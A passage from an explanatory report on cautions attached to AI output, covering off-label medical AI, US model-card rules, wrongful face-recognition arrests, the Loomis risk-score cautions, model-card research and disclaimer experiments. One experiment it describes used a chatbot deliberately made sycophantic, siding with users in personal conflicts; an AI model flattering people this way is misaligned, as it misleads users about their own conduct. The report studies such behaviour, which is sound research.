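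The interviews are weak evidence about how clinicians behave. The researchers invited 26 clinicians, but 18 declined, and the eight who took part all worked in academic or specialised hospitals. They described what they would want and how they expected colleagues to behave, but nobody observed them using a product. Still, several expected colleagues to ignore disclaimers, and clinicians have little obvious reason to exaggerate that.

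### How often doctors use AI devices off-label

No one appears to have a good count of how often doctors use AI devices outside their intended use. Researchers can estimate off-label prescribing by comparing a drug with the patient's diagnosis, but a hospital's records may not show whether a doctor read a scan properly or simply trusted an alert. Incomplete intended-use statements also make counting harder.

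The closest figure for off-label use comes from The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology*, which describes a 2022 survey with 491 respondents from US hospitals. Of the hospitals that used FDA-cleared imaging AI, 62% used it only in patients aged 22 and over, while 24% also used it in younger patients. For medical devices, the FDA generally counts patients under 22 as children, so some of this use may have been off-label. But the survey results do not include the ages for which the FDA had cleared each product, so the 24% is not an off-label rate.

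Many of these hospitals would have had trouble checking the scope themselves. Only 34% said they had received information about the training and validation data for all their tools, and 23% were not sure. Of the hospitals, 26% had tested every tool on images from their own patients.

*Impact of AI on radiology* reports on a 2024 survey of radiology staff in Europe. Of the roughly 420 respondents who had used AI tools, 169 (40%) knew neither how the law classified the tools nor what monitoring it required after sale. The question did not cover intended use, but users who do not know these rules may not know the product's limits either.

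A medical AI product may also reach people its maker did not have in mind. In the pilot survey reported in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025), one of the 42 respondents objected that approvals assume clinicians will work within their competence, which nobody can control. Less experienced staff are probably both the most in need of the AI's help and the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

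### Usage problems and recalls

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) concluded that departures from proper use "most often triggered recalls". They followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 of which were recalled. For each device, they also collected problem reports from an FDA database and safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries, and sorted the problems by type.

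Twelve of the 43 recalled devices had a report of a usage problem, a category that includes failure to use the software as the manufacturer expected. Eleven had a report of a software problem and ten had a report of an output problem, so usage problems were the most common by only one device. The researchers matched problem reports to devices but did not determine why each device was recalled, so their counts do not show that usage problems triggered the recalls.

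Usage problems were nevertheless associated with recalls. Makers recalled 39% of the 31 devices with such a report and 3.6% of the others. Devices with one kind of problem often have other features that make a recall more likely. After adjusting for these, Ren and colleagues estimated that a usage problem multiplied the recall rate by 3.33. Under their model, the true value has a 95% probability of lying between 0.97 and 10.71 (the 95% credible interval), so the effect could be very large or close to nothing.

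The link may also have little to do with AI. Software that came with a physical device accounted for 29 of the 43 recalls, and people can misuse the hardware too. A widely used product is likely to attract more reports of every kind as well. The study is a reason to investigate off-label use of AI devices, but it does not show how common such use is or how much harm it causes.

### Labels for AI, and a US rule that is about to end

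Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University have proposed "responsible use" labels for medical AI that are laid out like drug labels. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi says a label should state the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. Time matters because, for example, medical practice changed during the COVID-19 pandemic, so data from that period may mislead. Place matters because models often perform worse when a hospital elsewhere adopts them.

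She argues that time and place may be less useful for a generative model that can do many tasks, and that the label should name approved and unapproved uses. If a developer has tested a model that reads clinical notes and suggests billing codes, the label could disclose that the model tends to overbill for certain conditions. A hospital would not want to use the same model to decide who sees a specialist, although nothing about the model would prevent it.

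Developers and deployers would write the first version of the label, and someone would check its claims before the model went into use. Ghassemi suggests agencies of the US health department could be involved. She also expects developers to be more careful if they know they must disclose their data, because few would want to admit that they had trained a model only on conversations with men. If she is right, a label could improve a product even if no doctor read it. This is a reasonable guess, but she offers no measurements to support it. The proposal also has no legal force.

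In non-binding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that makers of AI-enabled device software describe the model's inputs, performance and known limitations in the labelling. The guidance includes a sample model card.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the health department that certifies software for electronic health records, went further with a rule called HTI-1. From January 2025, certified products that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 facts about it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists "Out of Scope Use" among these facts, next to intended use. The rule therefore made non-claims a federal requirement for certified products. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the resulting model cards to nutrition labels in a letter opposing ONC's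 plan to abolish them.

ONC abolished the AI model card requirement anyway in its final rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, which appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. It cut only 14, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but still removed the model cards. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

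Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for the decision: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, compliance was expensive, and ONC considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. The law firm Reed Smith notes that ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility at the proposal stage.

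The first reason fits what the Dutch clinicians expected of disclaimers. But most of the public comments opposed the change, and some argued that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy AI tools and oversee their safety. These teams can refuse a product or restrict its settings before any doctor sees it. If they used the cards, it matters much less that bedside doctors ignored them. The lack of demonstrated utility is also a weak argument against a requirement that had been in force for less than two years, though its supporters could not show a benefit either.

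ONC argues that the FDA is responsible for safety, but many predictive tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of devices. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same 31 facts in their purchase contracts and with every model update. Large hospitals may have the staff and bargaining power to do this, but small ones will probably find it harder.

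## Written cautions on face-recognition matches and criminal risk scores

Police officers and judges also act on AI output, and some are told explicitly what it does not establish. Many US police departments tell their officers that a face-recognition match is an investigative lead and does not establish who someone is. Wisconsin's highest court requires a list of cautions to accompany a computer's forecast of whether an offender will reoffend. Both sets of cautions are short and address trained people whose mistakes can put someone in jail.

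### Whether officers treat a match as a lead

A detective can upload a picture of an unknown suspect to a program that searches a database, often of mug shots, for similar faces. The program returns the closest candidates and may do so even if the culprit is not in the database. The St. Louis face-recognition policy therefore calls the results "nonscientific" and adds that they "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision".

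The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined whether officers follow such rules. It used government contracts, media reports and public records requests to identify 75 departments that use face recognition. Forty shared records of cases that had led to arrests, but 17 of those gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23 departments, 15, across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, the arrests broke the department's own policy. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

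The Post also examined eight wrongful arrests. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that police failed to check alibis in six of them, did not collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

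These records cannot show how often officers obey the caution. The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments, so a department with one uncorroborated arrest counts the same as one with fifty. When an officer gets a match, finds no other evidence against the person and drops the lead, there is no arrest to record. Miami police ran 2,500 searches from 2020 to 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests, according to the AI Incident Database. Officers may have heeded the caution in many of the other 2,300 or so searches, or most of those searches may have found nobody of interest. Fewer than 7% of the defendants learned that police had used the technology.

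Some investigators treat face-recognition matches as leads. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, for example, federal investigators used face recognition and then gathered phone location data and social media posts.

### The arrest of Christopher Gatlin

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis. The Washington Post reported the case from court records and interviews. Matthew Shute, a county transit detective, first studied blurry video, asked around at homeless shelters and repeatedly called Feldman, who had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. Months later, Shute uploaded a still from the video to a face-recognition program.

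The first written limit, in the program's manual, is that an image "needs to be high quality" to produce accurate candidates. The man in the still wore a hood and a surgical mask, but the program accepted the picture and returned several names. In the terms used for the file-tidying agent, the program's accuracy depended on a condition that the software did not check.

The policy's caution applied next, when Shute chose Gatlin from the candidates. Gatlin was a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent connection to the platform. Police did not approach him to ask where he had been that morning. By the time they arrested him, eight months had passed and he could no longer prove where he had been.

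Shute and a city detective, Matthew Welle, instead took a set of six photos to Feldman in August 2021. Feldman told them he still remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photo in the discard pile and pointed to another man, then said he was not sure. Welle encouraged him to picture the two men in a stocking cap. Feldman picked Gatlin, and Welle had him circle the photo and sign it.

On paper, the match was no longer the sole basis for the arrest. The police complaint stated only that Gatlin "has been identified", without explaining how, so anyone relying on it had no reason to think of the caution. Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. His public defender, Brooke Lima, found a mention of face recognition in the police report and researched how it worked. In February 2024, a judge watched the video of the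 photo lineup and threw out the identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

Lima asked Shute in court whether he thought this was a reliable way to identify a suspect. "I do not," he replied. That answer is easier to give after the case has collapsed, and it is unclear whether he had read the city's policy or the manual at the time. But he evidently had no trouble understanding the point. When he was investigating the assault, he had one name and no other suspects.

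### Why a lineup is poor corroboration

The wording "not the sole basis" leaves an officer to decide what other evidence counts. The obvious next step is to show the suspect's photo to a witness, but an identification made this way is much weaker evidence than it seems. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that the software may find someone so similar to the culprit that many people could not tell them apart.

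Suppose, with invented figures, that the software's candidate is guilty in 50 of 100 cases, and that witnesses pick out 40 of those 50. If the 50 innocent candidates looked no more like the culprit than the other people in the lineup, witnesses might pick five of them. Then 40 of the 45 candidates picked, or 89%, would be guilty. But the software chose the innocent candidates because they resembled the culprit. If witnesses pick 30 of them, only 40 of the 70 candidates picked, or 57%, are guilty, which is hardly better than the 50% before the lineup.

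Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind. In other cases, an officer just compared the two photos and thought they looked alike. Officers can therefore believe they are following the caution while adding almost no new information. A better caution would name the evidence that counts, such as a phone record or a fingerprint, and rule out lineups and photo comparisons like these.

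### Wrongful arrests up to late 2026

The number of publicly known cases has grown. Wessler counted at least seven in an earlier article, the Post counted eight in January 2025, and Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* gave ten that August. Yu and Wessler list 14, and ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) gives 15 as of June 2026. None of those 15 was in Kentucky, so the 2024 arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio by police in Florence, Kentucky, brings the total to at least 16. The Post's eight also include Jason Vernau, whom the ACLU leaves out, presumably because the software matched him correctly. He was the man in the video, but a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip.

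The growth does not show that officers are becoming more careless, because cases can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list, went to jail in 2021.

The case of Williams, who spent six months in jail, shows how a caution can get lost before it reaches the people who need it. Someone had fraudulently withdrawn money from bank branches in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators, and one of them ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in the first county that the name came from "facial recognition software", but did not say who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties were told only that someone had "recognized" her. A rule about face-recognition matches could hardly have helped those officers, although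 they could still have checked whether Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, had been in Maryland.

The judge who signs an arrest warrant could also apply the caution, but only if the officer discloses the weak points. Robert Dillon is suing over his arrest for allegedly trying to lure a child in a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home in Fort Myers, Florida. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer did not tell the court that the image was low quality or that a search of licence-plate cameras had found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area.

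In Osorio's case, a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling lets Osorio's lawsuit against the detective proceed (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the fraudulent check. According to his complaint, Florence policy allows officers to use matches only as leads. The Post had already found four people whom Florence police arrested after a match without independent corroboration, and the local prosecutor had defended letting officers "use common sense". The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided whether he is liable. Even so, the ruling may do more than the policy did to make officers corroborate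 matches, because an officer who doesn't now risks having to pay damages.

### The rules Detroit accepted

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. An image examiner for the state had picked him out of hundreds of possible matches, and later described in detail how closely his lips and facial hair matched. The state police told the Post that they rely on investigators to corroborate their leads, but the Detroit investigators relied partly on the examiner's finding.

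Detroit had no specific policy on face recognition at the time, according to a police statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). The city then created one that included three independent sign-offs. Even so, in February 2023 its police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking.

Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city settled, agreeing to pay $300,000 and follow binding rules. The main rules appear in ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* and ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*.

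| Weak point in earlier cases | Detroit's rule |
|---|---|
| An officer treats the match as proof | No arrest based solely on a match |
| A witness picks the lookalike | No lineup without independent, reliable evidence linking the person to the crime, and no arrest based solely on a lineup that directly follows a match |
| Courts and defence lawyers do not learn how poor the search was | Examiners must disclose what makes a search less reliable to detectives, courts and lawyers |
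| Officers do not know the risks | Training that covers the higher error rates for people of colour |

The city also had to audit earlier cases. ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) gives the department 180 days to audit those from February 2017 to August 2023. If the only evidence for an arrest or a warrant was a match, or a match and a lineup, police must inform the prosecutor. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, and an ACLU summary (2024) explains that the city may not weaken the protections during that time.

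These rules still depend on people following them, so they are not quite an enforced limit. But they specify what counts as corroboration, which the St. Louis policy did not, and a court can enforce them.

The evidence of their effect is limited. Yu and Wessler list three wrongful arrests in Detroit, with none since February 2023. This is encouraging, but three known cases in the six-and-a-half-year audit period is only about one every 26 months. If cases continued to arise at random at that rate, a gap of two and a half years would still occur about 30% of the time. Some recent cases may also not have come to light. A count of arrests with and without independent evidence, before and after the rules, would be much more informative, but nobody appears to have published one.

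Officers can also evade local bans on face recognition. Lazzaro reports that some have asked colleagues in other jurisdictions to run searches for them.

### State v. Loomis and its five cautions

Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of committing another crime from an interview and their criminal record. The trial judge referred to the score and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

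Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company kept its method secret and the score described groups of people rather than him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the information used for the score, since it came from public records and his own answers. The court added that a sentence was individualized enough if the score was not its only basis, because judges know the case and are free to depart from the score.

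Under the conditions the court set in *State v. Loomis*, judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors support the sentence. Any sentencing report that contains a score must also carry written cautions. The left column below gives the five cautions listed in the Harvard Law Review's comment on the case.

| Caution | What a judge would still want to know |
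|---|---|
| The method is secret, so nobody can see how the program calculates scores | Which facts about this defendant raised the score |
| Scores rest on group data and cannot identify specific high-risk individuals | How many people with this score reoffended |
| Scores use a national sample, and nobody has validated them for Wisconsin | How accurate they are in Wisconsin |
| Studies "have raised questions" about whether scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk | Which studies, and how large the difference is |
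| The program was designed to help the corrections department after sentencing | Whether it works for sentencing at all |

The last caution describes a use of COMPAS comparable to the off-label use of a drug. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) records that the court also wanted judges to know that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

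### How much to discount a score

The Harvard comment's main objection is that the cautions encourage judges to doubt the score without indicating how much. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people with a certain score reoffend nationally (an invented figure). A judge who reads that nobody has validated the score in Wisconsin might still assume 60, lower it to 50 or ignore the score, and the caution gives no reason to prefer any of these. If a local study found that 45 of every 100 reoffend, the judge would have a reason to lower the estimate to about 45.

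Such studies were feasible. The comment cites one from California, which found that the scale for general reoffending met the conventional standard of accuracy but the scale for violence did not. A judge could respond by disregarding the violence score.

The wording on race, "raised questions", is vaguer than it had to be. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white ones. Other researchers disputed that this showed bias, so the phrase was partly accurate. But the court could have named the studies, given their figures and described the dispute. It did say that the cautions should be updated as new information became available.

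The comment also gives reasons to doubt that judges could use better information if they had it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The court had refused to let the company that developed the program file a brief. Judges also face pressure to use the scores, because some states require them and many legal scholars recommend them. A number can also act as an anchor, so that people adjust their own estimate towards it even if they have reason to distrust it.

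This last problem undermines one of the court's reasons for upholding the sentence, that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence that people often defer to automated advice without realising it. If so, a judge's sincere belief that the score didn't affect the sentence is not good evidence that it didn't.

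### Experiments on the Loomis cautions

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the cautions directly, though not on judges, in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. They gave 878 US laypeople with jury experience 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants used a machine's prediction to help them estimate the risk and decide whether to grant bail.

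The court's warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but did not change their bail decisions or make them better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. It made essentially no difference to put the warnings into plain language or to tell participants that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

One possible reason is that bail is either granted or refused. If a participant refuses bail whenever she puts the risk above 50%, a warning that lowers her estimates by five percentage points changes her decision only for defendants whose risk she had put between 50% and 55%.

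Engel and Grgić-Hlača then gave participants feedback, paid them for correct answers and added strong graphical warnings. Participants followed the machine's advice less, but they departed from it more often when it was closer to the truth. The stronger warning therefore did harm by making people avoid the advice too much.

Real judges decide under more pressure and with more experience, and sentencing differs from bail. The little evidence on judges concerns a different score, the Public Safety Assessment, which courts use before trial. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), researchers showed eight judges explanations of how different facts would have changed a defendant's score. Many were confused at first, and extra training did not alter their decisions. Several said that they often defer to the score, including some who claimed to focus on the details of the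 case. The study was very small, and the researchers suspect that its design caused some of the confusion.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment in which, according to preliminary data, giving a judge a criminal risk score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. If this holds more widely, the scores have little influence for a caution to correct. The experiment did not test cautions, but the same method could, by attaching them to some reports and not others.

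No published study appears to have tested how the Loomis cautions affect actual sentencing decisions. Wisconsin requires the cautions in every report with a score, so, as with drug labels, researchers have no group in the state to compare against that sees the score without them.

### What the two cautions leave out

Both cautions limit what an official should conclude, but neither supplies the missing evidence. A detective who reads that a match is only a lead still has just a name, with no fingerprint to support it. A judge who reads the five cautions still has no figures on the risk score's accuracy in Wisconsin. Heeding either caution takes more work than ignoring it, and the suspect or offender suffers if the official makes a mistake.

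Neither caution makes it much harder to misuse a match or a score. The program in St. Louis could have rejected a half-covered face, or withheld the candidates' photos from a lineup until the detective had entered independent evidence. The Loomis rule comes closer, because it requires judges to explain their reasons other than the risk score. But nearly every case offers such reasons, such as the seriousness of the crime or a criminal record, so a judge can satisfy the rule without changing the sentence.

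The Harvard comment would go further and exclude programs with secret methods, or restrict the scores until there are more studies. Judges would then rely on their own intuition about who will reoffend, which nobody had validated in Wisconsin either. Detroit's rules also have a drawback. Police can no longer make an arrest based only on a match and a witness, and some of the suspects they don't arrest will be guilty.

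## Experiments with model cards and AI disclaimers

The cautions that come with most AI products are much less formal than those for a medical device or a Wisconsin risk score. A developer who shares a model online may publish a model card, a short document describing the model's uses, test results and limits. A company that runs a chatbot usually adds a line warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. Both are easy to change, so researchers have been able to experiment with them.

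*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) proposed model cards so that people choosing a model could compare candidates on ethical grounds as well as on performance. Hugging Face, one of the most popular sites for sharing models, shows a card on each model's page. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) reports that the site does not check the cards' content.

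### What developers leave out of model cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 43% had a model card, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the 32,111 cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
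|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described a model's training about four times as often as its limits. The share of model cards with a limitations section was also falling.

Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 came from tools that build a model and draft part of its card automatically. Software can get developers to publish a section they would otherwise skip. Bhat and colleagues tried a tool that only prompts data scientists to fill in the card while they are still programming. In a test with 16 people, those who had the tool thought more carefully about ethical concerns. But a model's limits are harder to report automatically than its carbon emissions, because a template would list the same limits for every model.

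Later counts vary widely. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of about two million models had a card, with a median length of 238 words. A manual check of 500 models in *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found no out-of-scope uses listed for 99% of them and no section on bias, risks and limitations for 96%. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) reports stated technical limitations for 16.7% of about 97,900 models and stated intended uses for 0%, though the 0% almost certainly means that the software failed to find the statements. By contrast, a keyword check in *Learning From the Best* (2026) found something on intended use, limits, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. Popular models have better cards, but a deployer who picks a model at random will probably find no stated limits.

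### Adding detailed cards to 42 models

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card changes how many people download a model. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers posted 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and did the same for 92 similar models without a new card.

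They used a method called difference-in-differences. If downloads of the models with new cards rise by 10% while downloads of the comparison models rise by 4%, the method credits the cards with 6 percentage points. It assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the cards. The researchers first divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average, so that the most popular models would not dominate the result, and then fitted this equation:

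downloads = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the model got a card, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 after the cards went up, 0 before) + β₃ × (1 if both are true, otherwise 0)

Here β₂ is the change in the comparison group, β₂ + β₃ is the change in the models with new cards, and β₃ is the estimated effect of the card.

In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. But that batch had only 16 models. In the first batch, with 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group, a difference (β₃) of about −0.2 percentage points. Across all 42 models, the average rise was about 12%.

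Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after both batches, and a holiday should also have reduced downloads in the comparison group. With only 16 models, a few that happened to become popular that month could have produced much of the 29%. Liang and colleagues call for larger studies.

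Even a solid increase in downloads would not show that people used the models more safely. Suppose that 100 people download a model each week, 80 for uses within its scope and 20 for uses outside it. A new card might attract 35 more suitable users and put off 6 unsuitable ones, or it might attract 29 more unsuitable ones. Weekly downloads would rise to 129 in both cases. A good limits section might also reduce downloads by persuading unsuitable users to look elsewhere.

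The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of stating a model's limits, because each model got a whole card. People may have downloaded more because the cards told them what the models did or how to run them. *Learning From the Best* has a similar problem. It compares card length, among other features, with popularity, but does not distinguish a card that explains the model's limits from one that is just long. To isolate the effect of the limits section, Hugging Face could give some models a full card and others a card without that section, then ask a sample of users what they did with the model.

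### What developers write as out-of-scope use

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, read 265 model cards and similar documents that discussed ethics. About 27% listed out-of-scope uses. The share among all cards must be lower, since the researchers had excluded documents with no ethical content.

About 53% of the out-of-scope statements concerned critical tasks. For example, the developer of a model that guesses someone's personality from their writing warned against using it for important decisions about employment, education or legal matters. This limit is useful because an employer might well be tempted to use the model for hiring. Another 31% concerned how people deploy the model. The developer of Falcon-180B, a large language model, ruled out "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation". A deployer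 cannot learn from this which risks to assess or what assessment would be adequate, and the statement could apply to any AI product.

The advice on reducing risks was often just as general. About 30% of it was to assess the risks of the deployer's own use, and another third consisted of suggestions such as taking "appropriate" measures. Only 22% covered concrete techniques, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Some developers did much better. For example, the card for a model that detects toxic comments has a table of its performance for different ethnic groups, genders and disabilities, so deployers can see where the model is weak.

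Model cards therefore have the same gaps as the intended-use statements of medical AI products, and there is no regulator to ask for more detail. Developers of open models have an excuse, because they often give their work away and cannot foresee who will use it, but they know what they tested and could at least write that down.

### What analysts made of a standard card and an interactive one

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 analysts who used AI models at work but had no formal training in AI. The analysts first saw an ordinary card for a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly explain what the model did, and one thought the training data was the model.

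The sections on limits worked no better. One analyst agreed that unintended uses were important but asked, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" The researchers concluded that sections on unintended uses, ethics and safety are too ambiguous for people to act on. Another analyst expected to lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds if the information was hard to find.

The analysts then saw an interactive card that let them type in their own sentences, upload data and compare the model's accuracy for different groups. It used less jargon and showed a warning when a result was based on very few examples. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand. Some of the improvements, such as plainer language and a summary at the top, would work just as well on an ordinary card.

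The interviews probably make the new design look better than it is. Everyone saw it second, after struggling with the same model, and got a demonstration from the people who built it. Nobody had to choose a model or decide whether to use one, so the study shows what analysts understood and liked but not what they would do. Two analysts worried that more safety guidance could give users a false sense of security.

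### Disclaimers shown with AI answers

Three randomised experiments tested disclaimers on people getting advice from an AI: *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026); *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024); and *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The last two were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their analysis plan before collecting the data.

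| Experiment | Participants | Wording and placement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | 186 medical students | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", displayed prominently | 15.9% changed their diagnosis to match the AI's, compared with 15.3% without the warning |
| Bo and colleagues | 400 online workers, about 100 of whom saw the disclaimer | A reminder after each answer to verify it and adapt it to the problem | Better choices about when to follow the AI on logic questions, but not on estimates |
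| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2,610 online participants | A banner above the whole chat, in three versions from "This chatbot is AI, not human" to an explicit warning about flattery and its harms | Slightly less trust with the explicit warnings, no reliable change in how people judged their own conduct |

Kıyak and colleagues wrote three cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After a student chose one, the AI always argued for the other. The warning made almost no difference to how often students switched, but about five in six kept their own diagnosis anyway, so there was little reliance on the AI to reduce. The confidence interval is also wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a student switching. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, the researchers could not tell whether students were right to ignore the advice.

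Bo and colleagues could tell, because their questions had right answers. Participants answered difficult logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from an AI. They earned a small bonus for accuracy. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong on purpose. The researchers' main measure was:

share of good advice that people followed ÷ share of bad advice that people followed

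If people follow 60% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, the ratio of the two shares is 1.5. If a disclaimer lowers the shares to 45% and 30%, the ratio is still 1.5, because people have become more suspicious without getting better at spotting mistakes. On the logic questions, the disclaimer significantly raised the ratio because people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad.

This is the best result for a generic disclaimer in these experiments, but it is fragile. The disclaimer did not significantly raise the number of correct answers and did not improve the ratio on the bean estimates. Most participants finished in about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues expect that people would start to ignore the message if they saw it every day.

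In the largest experiment, participants told a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. Ibrahim and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic by taking the participant's side. The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings reduced trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They reduced participants' belief that they were in the right by only 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, which could have been chance, and did not reliably make them more willing to apologise or make amends.

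The results are less clear-cut than Ibrahim and colleagues' conclusion that warnings change what people think of an AI but not how much it influences them, since a drop of 0.09 is not very different from one of 0.11. The researchers had said in advance that 0.15 was the smallest benefit worth having. For the explicit warnings, the confidence intervals rule out a benefit of that size in only one of four comparisons. The experiment does show that any benefit is small. It also recorded only what people said they would do, and some may have behaved differently afterwards.

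Other attempts to make people generally more careful have also had inconsistent results. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, telling participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice improved performance in only one of four experiments. *But it sounded confident*, a paper on medical chatbots, reports that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion, depending on the symptoms.

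Moving the disclaimer may not help either. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found no significant effect of placement among 52 respondents, but the study is too small to settle the question. It also relied on people's own ratings of how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Those ratings are hardly credible, because respondents who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, nearly as high as those who saw one.

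### Saying where the model fails

A generic disclaimer applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help people decide which ones to check. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people deal with false answers from AI in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while information about where a system tends to fail looked more promising. But they found few studies of such information, and none that compared a risky topic with a safer one.

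Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) ran the most direct test, in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They asked 225 people to detect fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. One group worked alone, a second had help from a simulated AI, and a third had the same AI but also saw notes such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" on the kinds of items the AI often got wrong.

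On the review and bird tasks, people who had the AI with notes were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but people who had the AI without notes were not. However, the two AI groups did not differ significantly from each other. Each group had only about 25 people per task, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the notes.

The notes helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI confused. People with only the AI did worse on these birds than people with no help, because they trusted its mistakes. People with both the AI and the notes did significantly better than people with only the AI. For satellite images, the notes made no overall difference, perhaps because people were already about 90% accurate without help.

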